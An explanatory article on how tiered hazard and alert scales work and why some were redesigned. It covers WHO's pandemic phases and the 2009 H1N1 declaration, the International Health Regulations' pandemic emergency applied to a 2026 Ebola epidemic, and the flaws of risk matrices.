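# Tiered hazard and alert scales that were redesigned or abandoned

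## How a tiered alert scale works

A tiered alert scale sorts a danger into one of a few ordered categories, usually three to six, and gives each category a number, a word or a colour. Hurricanes run from Category 1 to Category 5. Australian fire agencies rate a day's fire danger Moderate, High, Extreme or Catastrophic. Between 2002 and 2011 the US government rated the risk of terrorism with five colours, from green up to red. Agencies also call the categories levels, tiers, phases, stages or conditions, with much the same meaning.

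A tiered alert scale looks simple, and people tend to treat it that way. Fearnley and Beaven (2018), in *Volcano alert level systems*, compare it to a black box because everyone sees the readings that go in and the level that comes out, but few people ask how the readings are turned into a level. Several well-known scales have failed at that step, and governments have then redesigned or abandoned them.

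### Why officials use levels

On 15 December 1989 the eruption of Redoubt, a volcano in Alaska, cut the power in all four engines of a Boeing 747. The aircraft lost 4 km of height before the crew restarted the engines, about 1 km above the nearby peaks. The scientist in charge of the Alaska Volcano Observatory wanted a simple way to warn airlines and proposed a four-colour scheme. In an email that Fearnley and Beaven quote, the scientist recalled that every specialist at the next staff meeting wanted something added, and the scheme grew at once into a 6 × 6 matrix. The matrix would have held more information, but a flight dispatcher has no time to read 36 cells. After the meeting the observatory went back to four colours, and in 2005 the International Civil Aviation Organisation adopted the code. The editorial *Early warning systems for pandemics* also supports alert levels in general as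 a shorthand that reaches a wide range of people with a short, clear message.

Alert scales use levels for both speed and coordination. The White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (2002), which created the colour-coded terrorism alert scale, gave "a common vocabulary" for discussing threats as one of its purposes. Federal agencies that already had warning systems had to bring them into line with the new one, though military facilities were exempt. States, cities and private firms could choose whether to follow it.

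Alert levels also let people agree in advance on what will trigger a response. A council that must decide at midnight whether to evacuate 400 homes will argue about cost, blame and the quality of the forecast. If it has that argument in a dry month and writes down a threshold, it only has to check the instruments on the night. Health officials in the Italian region of Lombardy have built such a scale for respiratory epidemics. *Monitoring and Early Warning System* (2025) describes its levels, from "ordinary regime" to "epidemic activation", along with the thresholds for each surveillance system and what each part of the health service must do at each level.

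Alert levels leave out information. A volcano's activity does not change in steps, so an observatory that reports one of four colours does not show how close the volcano is to the next level. Some volcanologists would therefore scrap levels and give officials probabilities instead. Fearnley and Beaven, who drew on interviews and observation at the five US volcano observatories between 2007 and 2009, take a different view. They found that levels did raise awareness, but that users also needed telephone calls, meetings and written statements to understand the situation well enough to act. Although this evidence comes from one country and one hazard, it fits the idea that a level can prompt a response but seldom contains enough information to guide it.

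### The seven parts

In a hypothetical riverside town, water enters the lowest houses when the river reaches 5.0 m on the bridge gauge. The council uses a flood scale with three levels.

Indicators are the measured quantities that the scale uses. The town has two: the height of the river at the bridge and the rain forecast upstream over the next 24 hours. Height is a lagging indicator, reliable but late, because the water has already arrived when the gauge rises. The rain forecast is a leading indicator, which gives earlier notice but is wrong more often. At six on a Monday evening, the gauge reads 3.0 m and the forecast is for 60 mm. Indicators fail when harm comes by a route that nobody measures. For example, a cloudburst over the town can overwhelm the drains and flood a low street while the river stands at 2.5 m and the hills upstream are dry. Real agencies also face indicators that mislead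 at the start of an event. The WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Risk Management Guidance* (2017) warns against relying early in a pandemic on the case-fatality ratio, the share of known cases who die, and suggests the share who need mechanical ventilation as a possible substitute.

An aggregation rule then turns the indicators into one result. The town estimates the coming peak:

expected peak (m) = height at the bridge (m) + 0.02 × forecast rain (mm)

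On Monday evening that gives 3.0 + 1.2 = 4.2 m. The weakness of a sum is that different situations can produce the same total. A river at 4.4 m with no rain forecast scores 4.4, and so does a river at 2.4 m with 100 mm forecast. The officer on duty sees the same number whether the river is already nearly full or the danger depends on a forecast. If the council instead called the top level whenever the river passed 4.0 m *or* the forecast reached 100 mm, both nights would qualify, but neither would if it required both conditions together. Some scales have no formula. For the terrorism colours, the White House prescribed "qualitative assessment, not quantitative calculation", in which officials weighed how credible, well corroborated, specific or imminent, and grave a threat was.

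Cut points divide the result into levels. In the town, Level 1 covers an expected peak below 3.5 m, Level 2 runs from 3.5 m up to 4.5 m, and Level 3 starts at 4.5 m, so Monday's 4.2 m is Level 2. Level 3 begins half a metre below the doorsteps because the estimate can be wrong by about that much. The choice of cut point depends partly on whether a false alarm or a missed event would do more harm. *Reframing early warning for Nipah virus in Bangladesh* (2026) proposes very low cut points for a virus that kills a large share of those it infects, and accepts that some alarms will be false. A single suspected case with encephalitis (inflammation of the brain) would be enough if the patient had, for instance, drunk raw date palm sap, and so would two unexplained encephalitis cases in one locality within seven days. A cut point can also be a number of places. Under WHO's old rule, as Medical Xpress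 (2013) reported it, a pandemic required community outbreaks in at least two of WHO's regions and in at least two countries of one region, regardless of how ill people became.

The town's cut points don't distinguish between extreme cases because the top level, Level 3, is open-ended. It covers both an expected peak of 4.6 m, which would leave every house dry, and one of 7.0 m, which would put two metres of water in the lowest house.

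Someone must then have the authority to declare the level. In the town, this is the duty flood officer. By midnight the gauge reads 3.4 m, forecasters expect another 70 mm of rain, and the expected peak has risen to 4.8 m, which is Level 3. The crest will reach the bridge at noon, and an evacuation takes eight hours. If the officer waits until five in the morning to consult the mayor, only seven hours remain, which is too little time to evacuate. Real scales give this authority to officials of very different rank. The US Attorney General assigned the terrorism alert colours after consulting the president's homeland security adviser. The Bangladesh proposal would let health officers in each subdistrict act before a laboratory confirms anything. Officials do not always base the declaration on instrument readings alone. Fearnley and Beaven cite earlier research in which scientists consulted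 locally and considered social and political factors when they chose a volcano's level.

Attached actions are what a level obliges or advises people to do. At Level 1 the town only reads its gauge. At Level 2 the council closes the riverside car park and delivers sandbags to 60 houses, and at Level 3 it moves 400 households to the school. That last action fails if nobody has checked the school's capacity, because the school holds 300 people and 400 households contain perhaps 900. Some real scales have no attached actions. The US and New Zealand volcano levels, for example, only describe what a volcano is doing, whereas the Japanese levels specify danger areas and the extent of evacuation. Since 2013, WHO's guidance has separated the global pandemic phases from national action because, as WHO (2013) explained, a global phase is an "average" of the situation in all countries. A scale can also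 have more levels than distinct actions. The committee that reviewed WHO's response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, in WHO's *Strengthening response to pandemics and other public-health emergencies*, found "more stages than differentiated responses" in the phases then in force.

A step-down rule sets when a level comes down. The town lowers its level once the expected peak has stayed more than 0.3 m below the cut point for 12 hours, so it leaves Level 3 below 4.2 m and Level 2 below 3.2 m. Without that margin, the level would change each time the forecast moved a few centimetres across a cut point. But the margin can also produce a stuck level, one that outlasts the reason for raising it. If the expected peak hovers between 3.2 m and 3.5 m for six weeks in a wet winter, Level 2 stays in force and the car park stays shut, although the forecast never returns to the 3.5 m that triggers it. The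 terrorism colours had no numerical rule for coming down, only a review "at regular intervals".

One remedy is a sunset, a date on which an alert lapses unless somebody renews it. In *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011), the White House promised an end date for every alert in the system that replaced the colour-coded scale. Taylor (2011) explained in *USA transitions to National Terrorism Advisory System* that alerts would expire automatically and that there would be no constant blanket warning. In the invented town, a 72-hour sunset on Level 2 would mean that every three days the officer had to either justify keeping the car park closed or reopen it.

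The public sees the signal, which is a number, a word or a colour. The town shows amber for Level 2 and red for Level 3, on a sign at the bridge and in text messages. If the county across the river has four levels and uses amber for the third, at which people must leave, a family that has moved there from the town might see amber and only move their car. Australia's 2022 redesign dealt with a problem of this kind. *New Fire Danger Ratings launching on 1 September 2022*, from Western Australia's fire department, DFES, lists national consistency in the public display as one of the redesign's aims. Each Australian level now has an instruction as well as a name. The National Emergency Management Agency's *Knowing The Australian Fire Danger Ratings Could Save Your Life* pairs Moderate with "Plan and prepare" and Catastrophic with advice to leave areas at risk of bushfire. A level can also be set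 without a public signal. Under the 2002 directive, the Attorney General decided case by case whether to announce a terrorism level to the public.

### Three kinds of scale that look alike

The levels on a five-colour alert scale can mean quite different things from one scale to another, and a user who misunderstands what they mean will judge the scale by the wrong standard.

Hurricane categories classify existing storms by wind speed. A storm's current category comes from measurement, although forecasts of its category for the next day can be wrong.

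Fire danger ratings are conditional forecasts that describe how dangerous conditions would be "should a bushfire start", in the words of the Australian Fire Danger Rating System. A Catastrophic rating is therefore not a false alarm if no fire starts that day. This also makes the ratings hard to check, because they can be tested only on days with fires.

The terrorism colours and the 2009 version of WHO's pandemic phases were states of alert that an authority declared after weighing what it knew. Whether such a declaration is justified depends on the evidence available at the time, which is a separate question from whether it is accurate. If no attack follows an orange alert, there may have been no real threat, or the precautions may have worked, and outsiders can rarely tell which.

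These categories overlap. The town's flood scale is a declared alert based on a forecast, and volcano scales vary in whether they describe current activity or forecast what comes next. WHO now separates three acts that the public tends to confuse. Its phases describe the global situation, while its head may separately declare a pandemic and may also determine that there is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). A PHEIC is a legal status under the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs outbreaks crossing borders. Amendments to the regulations that entered into force on 19 September 2025 added a higher grade, the "pandemic emergency" (Burci, 2026, *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*).

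### Severity, spread, transmissibility and likelihood

Much of the trouble with real scales comes from four quantities that everyday speech lumps together as "how bad it is".

Severity is how much harm a hazard does to those it reaches. Food poisoning that sends ten of forty wedding guests to hospital is more severe than food poisoning that makes all forty mildly ill for a night. Spread is how widely the hazard has reached, in places or people. Head lice in every school in a county have spread further than head lice in one classroom. Transmissibility is how readily an infection passes from person to person. A cold, which can spread through an office in a week, is more transmissible than a bladder infection, which does not pass between people. Likelihood is the probability that a harmful event happens in a stated period. A 30% chance of rain tomorrow is a likelihood, and it does not indicate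 whether the rain would be a drizzle or a storm.

These quantities can vary independently, as past pandemics show. The WHO guidance puts the reproductive number, the average number of people whom one case infects, at 1.2 to 3.0 for the 1918 influenza and 1.1 to 1.8 for that of 2009. These ranges overlap, but its estimates of case fatality differ at least a hundredfold, at 2–3% for 1918 and 0.02% for 2009. A scale based only on transmissibility could have placed the two pandemics at the same level or at neighbouring ones. WHO therefore asks countries to assess transmissibility and seriousness of disease separately. It also asks them to assess impact, the strain on hospitals and other essential services, because even a mild infection can fill hospitals if enough people catch it at once. CDC, the US public health agency, also evaluates transmissibility and severity in its updated framework for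 influenza pandemics.

"Risk" usually combines likelihood and severity. The 2002 directive defined the risk of terrorism as both the probability of an attack and its gravity, so a move from yellow to orange could mean that an attack had become more probable or that the feared attack would be more severe, and the colour did not show which.

### The scales in outline

A scale's start date is hard to pin down because agencies revise a scale several times before they replace it. WHO issued pandemic guidance in 1999 and revised it in 2005 and 2009. The 2009 version kept six phases, the first three for preparedness and the rest for response, according to the WHO text reproduced in GMA News' *WHO Pandemic Phases*. The trade outlet Timberbiz traces Australia's older fire ratings to work by A. G. McArthur in the 1950s and 1960s. Those ratings had six levels by the time the fire agencies replaced them.

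| Scale | Years in force | Levels | What officials measured | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO pandemic phases | 1999–2013, with revisions in 2005 and 2009 | Six (2009 version) | Spread of a new influenza virus | Four phases, separate from national actions |
| US Pandemic Severity Index | 2007 to the mid-2010s | Five | Case-fatality ratio | A framework that scores transmissibility and severity separately |
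| Australian fire danger ratings (McArthur) | 1950s–60s to 2022 | Six (final version) | Weather and dryness of vegetation | Australian Fire Danger Rating System, four levels |
| Saffir–Simpson hurricane scale | Since the 1970s | Five | Sustained wind speed; also storm surge and pressure until 2010 | Nothing; still in use |
| CDC COVID-19 transmission levels | 2021–2022, as the basis of mask advice | Four | New cases and share of tests positive | COVID-19 Community Levels: three levels, with more weight on hospital data |
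| UK COVID-19 alert levels | From May 2020; since suspended | Five | Infections, their growth and pressure on hospitals, by judgement | Nothing |
| England's local COVID-19 tiers | October 2020–January 2021 | Three, later four | Case rates, their trend and pressure on hospitals | A national lockdown |
| US terrorism colour codes | March 2002–April 2011 | Five | Probability and gravity of an attack, by judgement | National Terrorism Advisory System: two types of alert at launch, each with an end date |

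## The WHO pandemic phases, which measured spread but not severity

WHO's pandemic phases were a scale for the spread of a new influenza virus, from its first infections in people to outbreaks in several parts of the world. Most countries built their pandemic plans around the phases. The scale became controversial in 2009, when WHO declared the highest phase for a virus that made most patients only mildly ill.

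### The six phases of 2009

WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness and response* (2009) set out the version of the phases in force that year. Phases 1 to 3 covered viruses that lived mainly in animals. In phase 1, nobody had reported a human infection with a circulating animal influenza virus. In phase 2, such a virus had infected people. In phase 3, it had caused scattered cases or small clusters, but it did not spread between people well enough to sustain a community outbreak.

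The table gives the criteria for the three higher phases. A reassortant is a virus that combines genes from different influenza viruses, and a "region" is one of the six areas into which WHO divides the world.

| Phase | Criterion | Estimated probability of a pandemic | Main action in affected countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Verified human-to-human transmission of an animal or human-animal reassortant virus that can sustain community-level outbreaks | Medium to high | Rapid containment |
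| 5 | Sustained community-level outbreaks of the same virus in two or more countries of one WHO region | High to certain | Response under the national plan |
| 6 | The phase 5 criterion, plus sustained community-level outbreaks in at least one country of another WHO region | Pandemic in progress | Response under the national plan |

These criteria cover how the virus passes between people and where it has done so, but not how many infected people fall seriously ill or die. A virus that caused only mild illness would qualify for phase 6 if it sustained outbreaks in as few as three countries. H5N1 bird flu killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections, but it did not raise the alert above phase 3 because it seldom passed from person to person.

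In the same guidance, WHO undertook to assess severity as early as possible on a separate three-point scale of Mild, Intermediate and Severe. The possible indicators were the case-fatality ratio, unusually severe illness, unexpected patterns of death and unusual complications. Governments could use the result to decide whether disruptive measures were justified. But WHO gave no thresholds for the three grades, and it advised caution in tying a global severity grade directly to national action. The guidance therefore listed actions for each phase but not for each grade of severity.

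In WHO's 1999 plan, the numbered phases began with the pandemic itself. WHO would confirm its start only if the new virus had spread between countries and the pattern of disease made serious illness and death likely in at least one part of the population. The 2005 version had no such condition for its top phase. It put more weight on the time before a pandemic, with separate alert phases for small and larger clusters of human cases. WHO recognised that people might find the boundaries between these phases unclear. The 2009 version replaced cluster size with a count of countries and regions, which outsiders could check. WHO kept six phases so that countries could fit the new definitions into their existing plans. By May 2007, nearly all member states had a plan based on the 2005 guidance.

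### From phase 3 to phase 6

Mexican health officials noticed an unusual amount of influenza-like illness in early 2009. On 23 April, laboratories in Canada and the United States found that the virus from Mexican patients was genetically identical to one from two children in California, both of whom had recovered. A review committee later appointed by WHO reported that, on 24 April, officials knew of nearly 1,000 cases in Mexico, most of them unconfirmed, including 59 deaths. Dividing deaths by cases gives a fatality rate of about 6%, which is higher than the usual estimate for the 1918 pandemic. This rate was very unreliable because doctors tend to find the most severe cases of a new disease first.

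On 25 April the Emergency Committee, a panel of outside experts who advise WHO's Director-General under the International Health Regulations, met by telephone. It concluded that the outbreak was a PHEIC, the first since the current regulations took effect in 2007, but that the world should stay in phase 3 until better information arrived. WHO posted the new phase definitions on its website the same day, so it had to apply them to a real outbreak before most governments could have adapted their plans.

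Two days later WHO declared phase 4. The main action for that phase was rapid containment, an attempt to stop a virus at its source with antiviral drugs, quarantine and limits on contact. By then Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom had also confirmed cases, and the committee advised that containment was already impossible. It instead recommended mitigation, meaning measures to reduce the harm from a virus that would spread anyway, and advised WHO to help develop a vaccine.

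Phase 5 followed on 29 April, with 148 confirmed cases in nine countries. Mexico and the United States, which belong to the same WHO region, both had human-to-human transmission. The announcement was partly meant to press countries without cases to start carrying out their plans. ISHN's *WHO raises pandemic alert to Phase 5* reproduces a statement in which WHO called the change a signal to ministries, drug companies and businesses to speed up their preparations. WHO also began sending antiviral drugs from its emergency stockpile to Mexico and 71 low-income countries.

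Information about severity improved during May. On 11 May WHO wrote that, outside Mexico, the virus tended to cause very mild illness in otherwise healthy people, although the patients who became severely ill were strikingly young. A week later Mexico had reported 68 deaths among 3,103 confirmed cases and the United States 5 deaths among 5,123, giving crude fatality ratios of 2.2% and 0.1%. Differences in who got tested probably explain much of the gap.

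By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases, and journalists expected phase 6 at any moment. Keiji Fukuda, WHO's acting head of health security, told them that phase 6 would mean wider spread, not that more people were becoming seriously ill. He acknowledged that people would expect concern to rise with the phase number. The Emergency Committee unanimously advised phase 6 on 11 June, and Margaret Chan, then Director-General, announced a pandemic that evening. She described it as moderate in severity and said that the overwhelming majority of patients had mild symptoms and recovered fully, often without treatment.

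WHO had therefore declared its highest level and called the disease moderate in the same announcement. Both statements were correct under its own rules. Calling the disease moderate did not change the phase or the actions WHO had attached to it.

Phase 6 mattered to national plans and vaccine supply. WHO later acknowledged, when explaining its 2013 guidance, that a pandemic declaration may bring legal or contractual agreements into force, and some governments had signed purchase contracts of that kind before the outbreak. But work on the vaccine began before Phase 6 was declared. WHO had defined the virus strain for manufacturers by late May, and under the 2009 guidance the decision to switch factories from seasonal to pandemic vaccine did not depend on a phase change.

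Governments ordered vaccine quickly, and the first doses arrived about five months later. Supplies were short at first because the vaccine strains grew poorly in eggs. By the time production caught up, public concern had faded in some countries, and trials had shown that one dose was usually enough, although planners had expected to need two. Some governments then had vaccine left over, while many populations had little or none throughout the pandemic. A severity grade might have led richer countries to order less, but they still would not have known when ordering that one dose would usually be enough.

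Governments also acted without waiting for WHO to raise the phase, and sometimes against its advice. Mexico closed schools around its capital while the alert was still at phase 3. Several countries banned pork from North America, although pork did not carry the infection, and one ordered the slaughter of all its pigs. WHO recommended throughout that countries keep their borders and trade open.

WHO lowered the alert more slowly than it had raised it. The 2009 guidance defined a "post-peak period", when influenza activity had fallen below its peak in most countries with adequate surveillance, and a "post-pandemic period", when activity in those countries had returned to seasonal levels. In early June 2010 the evidence suggested that the most intense activity had probably passed in many parts of the world, but the Emergency Committee thought it was too soon to relax, partly because winter had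 only just begun in the Southern Hemisphere. WHO ended phase 6 on 10 August 2010, fourteen months after declaring it. By then laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, a count that excluded many people who died without being tested.

### The dispute over the definition

From 2003, WHO's web page on pandemic preparedness opened by saying that an influenza pandemic occurs when a new virus appears against which people have no immunity and causes several simultaneous epidemics worldwide, with "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". On 4 May 2009, after a question from a CNN reporter, WHO shortened the sentence to mention only a new virus and a population without immunity. The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, later cited the edit as evidence that WHO had changed its definition so that it could declare a pandemic without showing that the disease was severe.

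WHO replied that the phrase had never been part of the formal definition, that it had never sent the phrase to member states, and that the phrase had been on its website "for some months". Doshi's 2011 article, *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza*, found that the phrase had been at the top of the page for more than six years and was consistent with descriptions in other WHO policy documents. A WHO communications officer had meanwhile admitted that the organisation had confused descriptions with definitions.

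Doshi's answer distinguishes a description, which tells readers what pandemics are generally like, from a definition, which states the conditions under which an event counts as one. WHO had published many descriptions of pandemic influenza, but in ten years of guidelines it had never formally defined it. It had defined the phases, and on 11 June 2009 it applied the definition of phase 6. The deleted phrase had no part in that decision, so the charge that the edit made the declaration possible is wrong. But WHO's assurance that "the definition" had never changed was empty, since there was no definition to change.

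Doshi does find a substantive change in the phase criteria. Under the 2005 guidelines, a pandemic virus had to be a new subtype, meaning a new combination of the two surface proteins that give influenza viruses their H and N numbers. H1N1 viruses had circulated among people for decades, so the 2009 virus would not have qualified. The 2009 guidelines required only a new reassortant, which the virus was. WHO is very unlikely to have undertaken the revision for the sake of this virus, although the publication date, 25 April 2009, looks suspicious. It had started the revision in November 2007 and put a draft out for public comment in October 2008, before anyone had detected the virus. The draft drew more than 600 comments.

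Doshi argues that the word "pandemic" must imply severity, because governments keep pandemic plans separate from their ordinary influenza programmes in the expectation that a pandemic will need a different response. If a pandemic can be as mild as seasonal influenza, the reason for separate plans disappears. WHO's review committee disagreed in its draft report of March 2011. It wanted WHO to measure the severity of every influenza epidemic, but held that WHO could do this and still define a pandemic by spread alone.

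The figures from 2009 support the committee's position on the definition. A level that depended on severity would have started near the top because of Mexico's first 59 deaths. WHO would then have had to lower it within weeks or explain which country's ratio it believed. But Doshi is right about the plans. By June WHO knew enough to call the pandemic moderate, but a government whose plan depended only on the phase could not use that information. According to Doshi, WHO briefly considered adding a severity index to the phases before it declared phase 6, but decided that developing one was too complex.

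### What the review committee found

Harvey Fineberg, an American physician, chaired the review committee, whose final report went to WHO's member states in *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (WHO, 2011). He noted in the preface that the committee had not judged individual countries or the cost-effectiveness of the response.

The review committee concluded that WHO had performed well in many ways, but had faced systemic difficulties and shown some shortcomings. It found "no evidence of malfeasance" in response to the suspicion that drug companies had influenced the declaration. WHO had fed that suspicion by keeping the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret during the pandemic, and the review committee asked for clearer standards and more open procedures for appointing experts. In its draft, it also criticized WHO for doing too little to clear up the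 confusion over the definition and for being reluctant to admit its own part in it.

The draft called for a simpler phase structure and for risk-based plans that would let countries respond flexibly to different scenarios. The committee attributed much of the trouble to a decade of planning around H5N1. That virus was highly lethal but spread poorly between people, so planners assumed that a pandemic would cause many deaths and that an outbreak might be contained. H1N1 contradicted both assumptions, because the vast majority of patients never needed a hospital and the virus reached several countries within days. Doshi accepts only part of this explanation, pointing out that the phrase about enormous numbers of deaths was on WHO's website by early 2003, when doctors had recorded only 18 human cases of H5N1.

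Chan told the committee that WHO had introduced phases in 1999 to raise preparedness gradually without alarming the public, but that they had the opposite effect.

The committee's broadest conclusion was that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic. Of the 194 countries bound by the regulations, 128 had answered a WHO questionnaire about their ability to detect and respond to outbreaks. Only 58% of those had national plans to build the required capacities, and just 10% said the capacities were fully in place. A better scale would not have helped countries without these capacities much, since a phase can only trigger actions a country is able to take.

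### Four phases from 2013, and COVID-19

WHO's 2013 guidance reduced the six phases to four. The interpandemic phase is the time between pandemics, and the alert phase begins when influenza caused by a new subtype is identified in humans. The pandemic phase is the period of global spread, and the transition phase covers the decline in global risk afterwards. National action no longer depends on the phase. WHO gave the example of two countries in the alert phase, one responding fully to an outbreak and the other still preparing. WHO's *Guidance for pandemic preparedness* therefore asks countries to prepare for several scenarios and to scale their measures to the severity they observe.

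This removed the mechanism that had caused trouble in 2009, when a count of countries triggered plans written for a far deadlier disease. It also left the global phase with little purpose beyond describing the world situation. In its own list of questions and answers, WHO said the new phases do take severity into account, because they reflect a global risk assessment that includes it. This is a weaker link than a criterion would be, since WHO lists no degree of severity at which the alert phase becomes the pandemic phase, and the definitions still refer to a new subtype and its spread.

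The phases also apply only to influenza, so they did not cover COVID-19, which is caused by a coronavirus. WHO's strongest legal instrument for it was the PHEIC, which Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared on 30 January 2020. When he called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March, the word had no legal effect because the International Health Regulations contained no such category. Tedros said at the time that it changed neither WHO's assessment of the threat nor what countries should do. Many governments and newspapers nevertheless treated 11 March as the start of the emergency, although WHO had formally declared one six weeks earlier.

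That January, the Emergency Committee had found the choice between a PHEIC and no PHEIC too restrictive. It suggested adding an intermediate level below a PHEIC, but the level that member states later added was above a PHEIC.

### The tests for a PHEIC and a pandemic emergency

The regulations apply two sets of criteria before the new level is considered. Under the first, a country must notify WHO of an event that meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious impact on public health, is unusual or unexpected, carries a significant risk of international spread, or carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. Severity therefore counts towards notification but is not required.

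The Director-General then decides whether the event is a PHEIC, after taking advice from an Emergency Committee. WHO's three conditions, as given in Global Times' *DR Congo Ebola outbreak not considered health emergency of int'l concern*, are that the event is "serious, sudden, unusual or unexpected", that it has implications for public health beyond the country's borders, and that it may require immediate international action. These conditions leave much to judgement. In June 2019 the committee advised that the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not meet all three, although the virus had crossed into Uganda that week. WHO declared a PHEIC for the same outbreak a month later.

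The 2024 amendments, in force since September 2025, define a "pandemic emergency" as a PHEIC that is caused by a communicable disease and meets all four conditions in the table. An event meets each of the first three if it already has the stated effect or "is at high risk of" having it. The table also applies the conditions to the 2009 influenza pandemic and to the 2026 Ebola epidemic, for which the evidence is given below.

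| Condition | What it tests | H1N1 in 2009 | Ebola in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide geographical spread "to and within multiple States" | Spread | Clearly met | Not met so far; the risk is a matter of judgement |
| Health systems in those states cannot cope | Disruption of health care, and severity only indirectly | Doubtful in most countries | Met in parts of Congo, but not in several countries |
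| "Substantial social and/or economic disruption", including to travel and trade | Disruption | Partly met, above all in Mexico | Plausible in eastern Congo |
| Need for rapid, equitable and better coordinated international action across government and society | The response required | Probably met | Met |

Severity is still not a separate condition. It matters only through the second condition, which a mild disease can also meet if enough people catch it at once. The second condition concerns the health systems of the states to which the disease has spread, so a collapse of hospitals in one country does not satisfy it. The new level therefore only partly corrects the fault of 2009. Wide spread of a mild disease is no longer enough, because the disease must also cause disruption or threaten to. But a disease that kills half its patients cannot reach the level while it stays mostly inside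 one country, unless the Director-General judges the risk of wider spread to be high.

The terms "wide" and "high risk" have no numerical definition, so the Director-General has more room for judgement than under the 2009 phases, which specified two regions and three countries.

### The Bundibugyo Ebola epidemic

The first large test came within a year. In mid-May 2026 health authorities declared an outbreak of Ebola in Ituri province, in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment. On 17 May Tedros determined that the outbreak was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency.

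The epidemic then grew far beyond its size in May. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), in its late August edition, reported 5,794 confirmed cases and 2,786 deaths in six provinces. On 17 November, Tedros told the Emergency Committee that there had been more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths (WHO, 2026), and WHO's fuller count for that day was 11,613 cases and 5,678 deaths in eight provinces. The latest Congolese data, relayed in Herriman's *Ebola outbreak update as of December 1* (2026), show 12,484 confirmed cases and 6,162 deaths, with 58 new cases on 1 December. New cases had slowed a little, from 70 a day between late August and mid-November to about 62 a day since then, but the epidemic was not under control.

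The true toll may be higher. Only 15% of new cases come from contacts already known to health workers, according to The Straits Times' *Congo’s Ebola cases exceed 12,000 as responders struggle to contain outbreak*. The article also cites a Reuters analysis of satellite images that found the official count may miss many deaths in two of the worst-hit areas. Of the 720 deaths WHO recorded in the three weeks to 17 November, 452 happened outside treatment centres.

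Almost half of the confirmed Ebola patients have died, whereas WHO estimated a fatality ratio of 0.02% for the 2009 H1N1 influenza. Ebola's ratio is more than two thousand times as high, though the figures are not strictly comparable because doctors confirm Ebola infections far more often than mild influenza. Ebola would rank far above H1N1 on a scale of severity but far below it on a scale of spread. H1N1 had reached more than 214 countries and territories by August 2010. Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026) reports 20 confirmed Ebola cases in Uganda, 9 in Kenya, and isolated cases in France and Nigeria. More than 99% of confirmed infections have occurred in Congo.

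On those numbers, the spread so far does not meet the first condition for a pandemic emergency. The argument for the higher level has to rest on the risk of wider spread. That argument is not weak, because the virus has crossed several borders, health workers miss most chains of transmission, and fighting keeps them out of some communities. In August the Emergency Committee called the epidemic's growth and geographic expansion a matter of "grave concern" (WHO, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026).

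The experience of the neighbouring countries weakens the case for the higher level. Uganda detected no new cases after 16 July and ended its outbreak that month. By mid-November Kenya and Nigeria had each begun the 42-day countdown after which a country can declare its outbreak over. Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of the sick or the dead, so a functioning health service has a better chance of stopping it than of stopping influenza. On 18 November Tedros determined that the epidemic remained a PHEIC. Sustained outbreaks in two or three neighbouring countries would considerably strengthen the case for the higher level, even if the virus became no more lethal.

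## Combining likelihood, spread and severity into one number

WHO's 2009 phases measured how far influenza had spread but not how ill it made people. One remedy is to combine both measures into a single level. Many scales do this, although hurricane categories now depend on wind alone. But a combined level can hide which quantity is high, and some methods of combining rank the lesser of two dangers higher.

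### The product, the maximum and the lookup table

The product is the most familiar method. Multiplying the probability of an event by the loss it would cause gives the expected loss, the average over many repetitions. For an epidemic the calculation can have three parts:

expected deaths = probability of an outbreak × people infected × share of infected people who die

Suppose two outbreaks have already begun, so the probability is 1 for both. Influenza that infects 100,000 people and kills 0.02% of them causes 20 deaths, as does Ebola that infects 40 people and kills half of them. Responders would need vaccine and hospital beds for the influenza outbreak, and isolation wards and contact tracers for the Ebola outbreak, but a scale based on expected deaths would put both at the same level. A 1% chance of an outbreak that kills 2,000 people also has an expected toll of 20, although the actual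 toll would be either zero or 2,000.

Multiplication also requires real measurements, but many organisations grade likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the grades. If each likelihood grade stands for a probability ten times that of the grade below, an event at grade 4 is 100 times as probable as one of the same severity at grade 2, but its score is only twice as high. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists this kind of arithmetic among 24 faults.

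The maximum takes the highest level that any one indicator reaches:

overall level = max(level for spread, level for severity)

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) describes a possible warning service for hail and wind that works this way. A storm counts as severe if its largest hailstones reach 50 mm or its gusts reach 35 metres per second. Light wind therefore cannot offset dangerous hail, as it could in an average. But a storm with large hail and light wind gets the same rating as one with large hail and violent wind. Under a maximum rule, the 2009 influenza could have reached the top level through its spread and the 2026 Ebola epidemic through its severity.

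A lookup table, usually called a risk matrix, has a row for each grade of likelihood and a column for each grade of severity, with a level in each cell. Its designers can put any level in any cell, so they can express judgements that no simple formula would produce. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, describes a literature search that found 30 different risk matrices in papers that recommended them as best practice.

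### Where risk matrices go wrong

The matrix below uses a common layout in which likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, with cut points at one third and two thirds. A severity of 1 is the worst loss on the scale.

| | Low severity (below 0.33) | Medium severity (0.33–0.67) | High severity (above 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High likelihood (above 0.67)** | Medium | High | High |
| **Medium likelihood (0.33–0.67)** | Low | Medium | High |
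| **Low likelihood (below 0.33)** | Low | Low | Medium |

Suppose a town has money to deal with only one of two hazards. A landslide has a likelihood of 0.35 and a severity of 0.68, so the matrix rates it High. A flood has a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.65, so the matrix rates it Medium. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives an expected loss of 0.24 for the landslide and 0.42 for the flood. A town that followed the matrix would spend its money on the landslide, although the flood's expected loss is almost twice as large.

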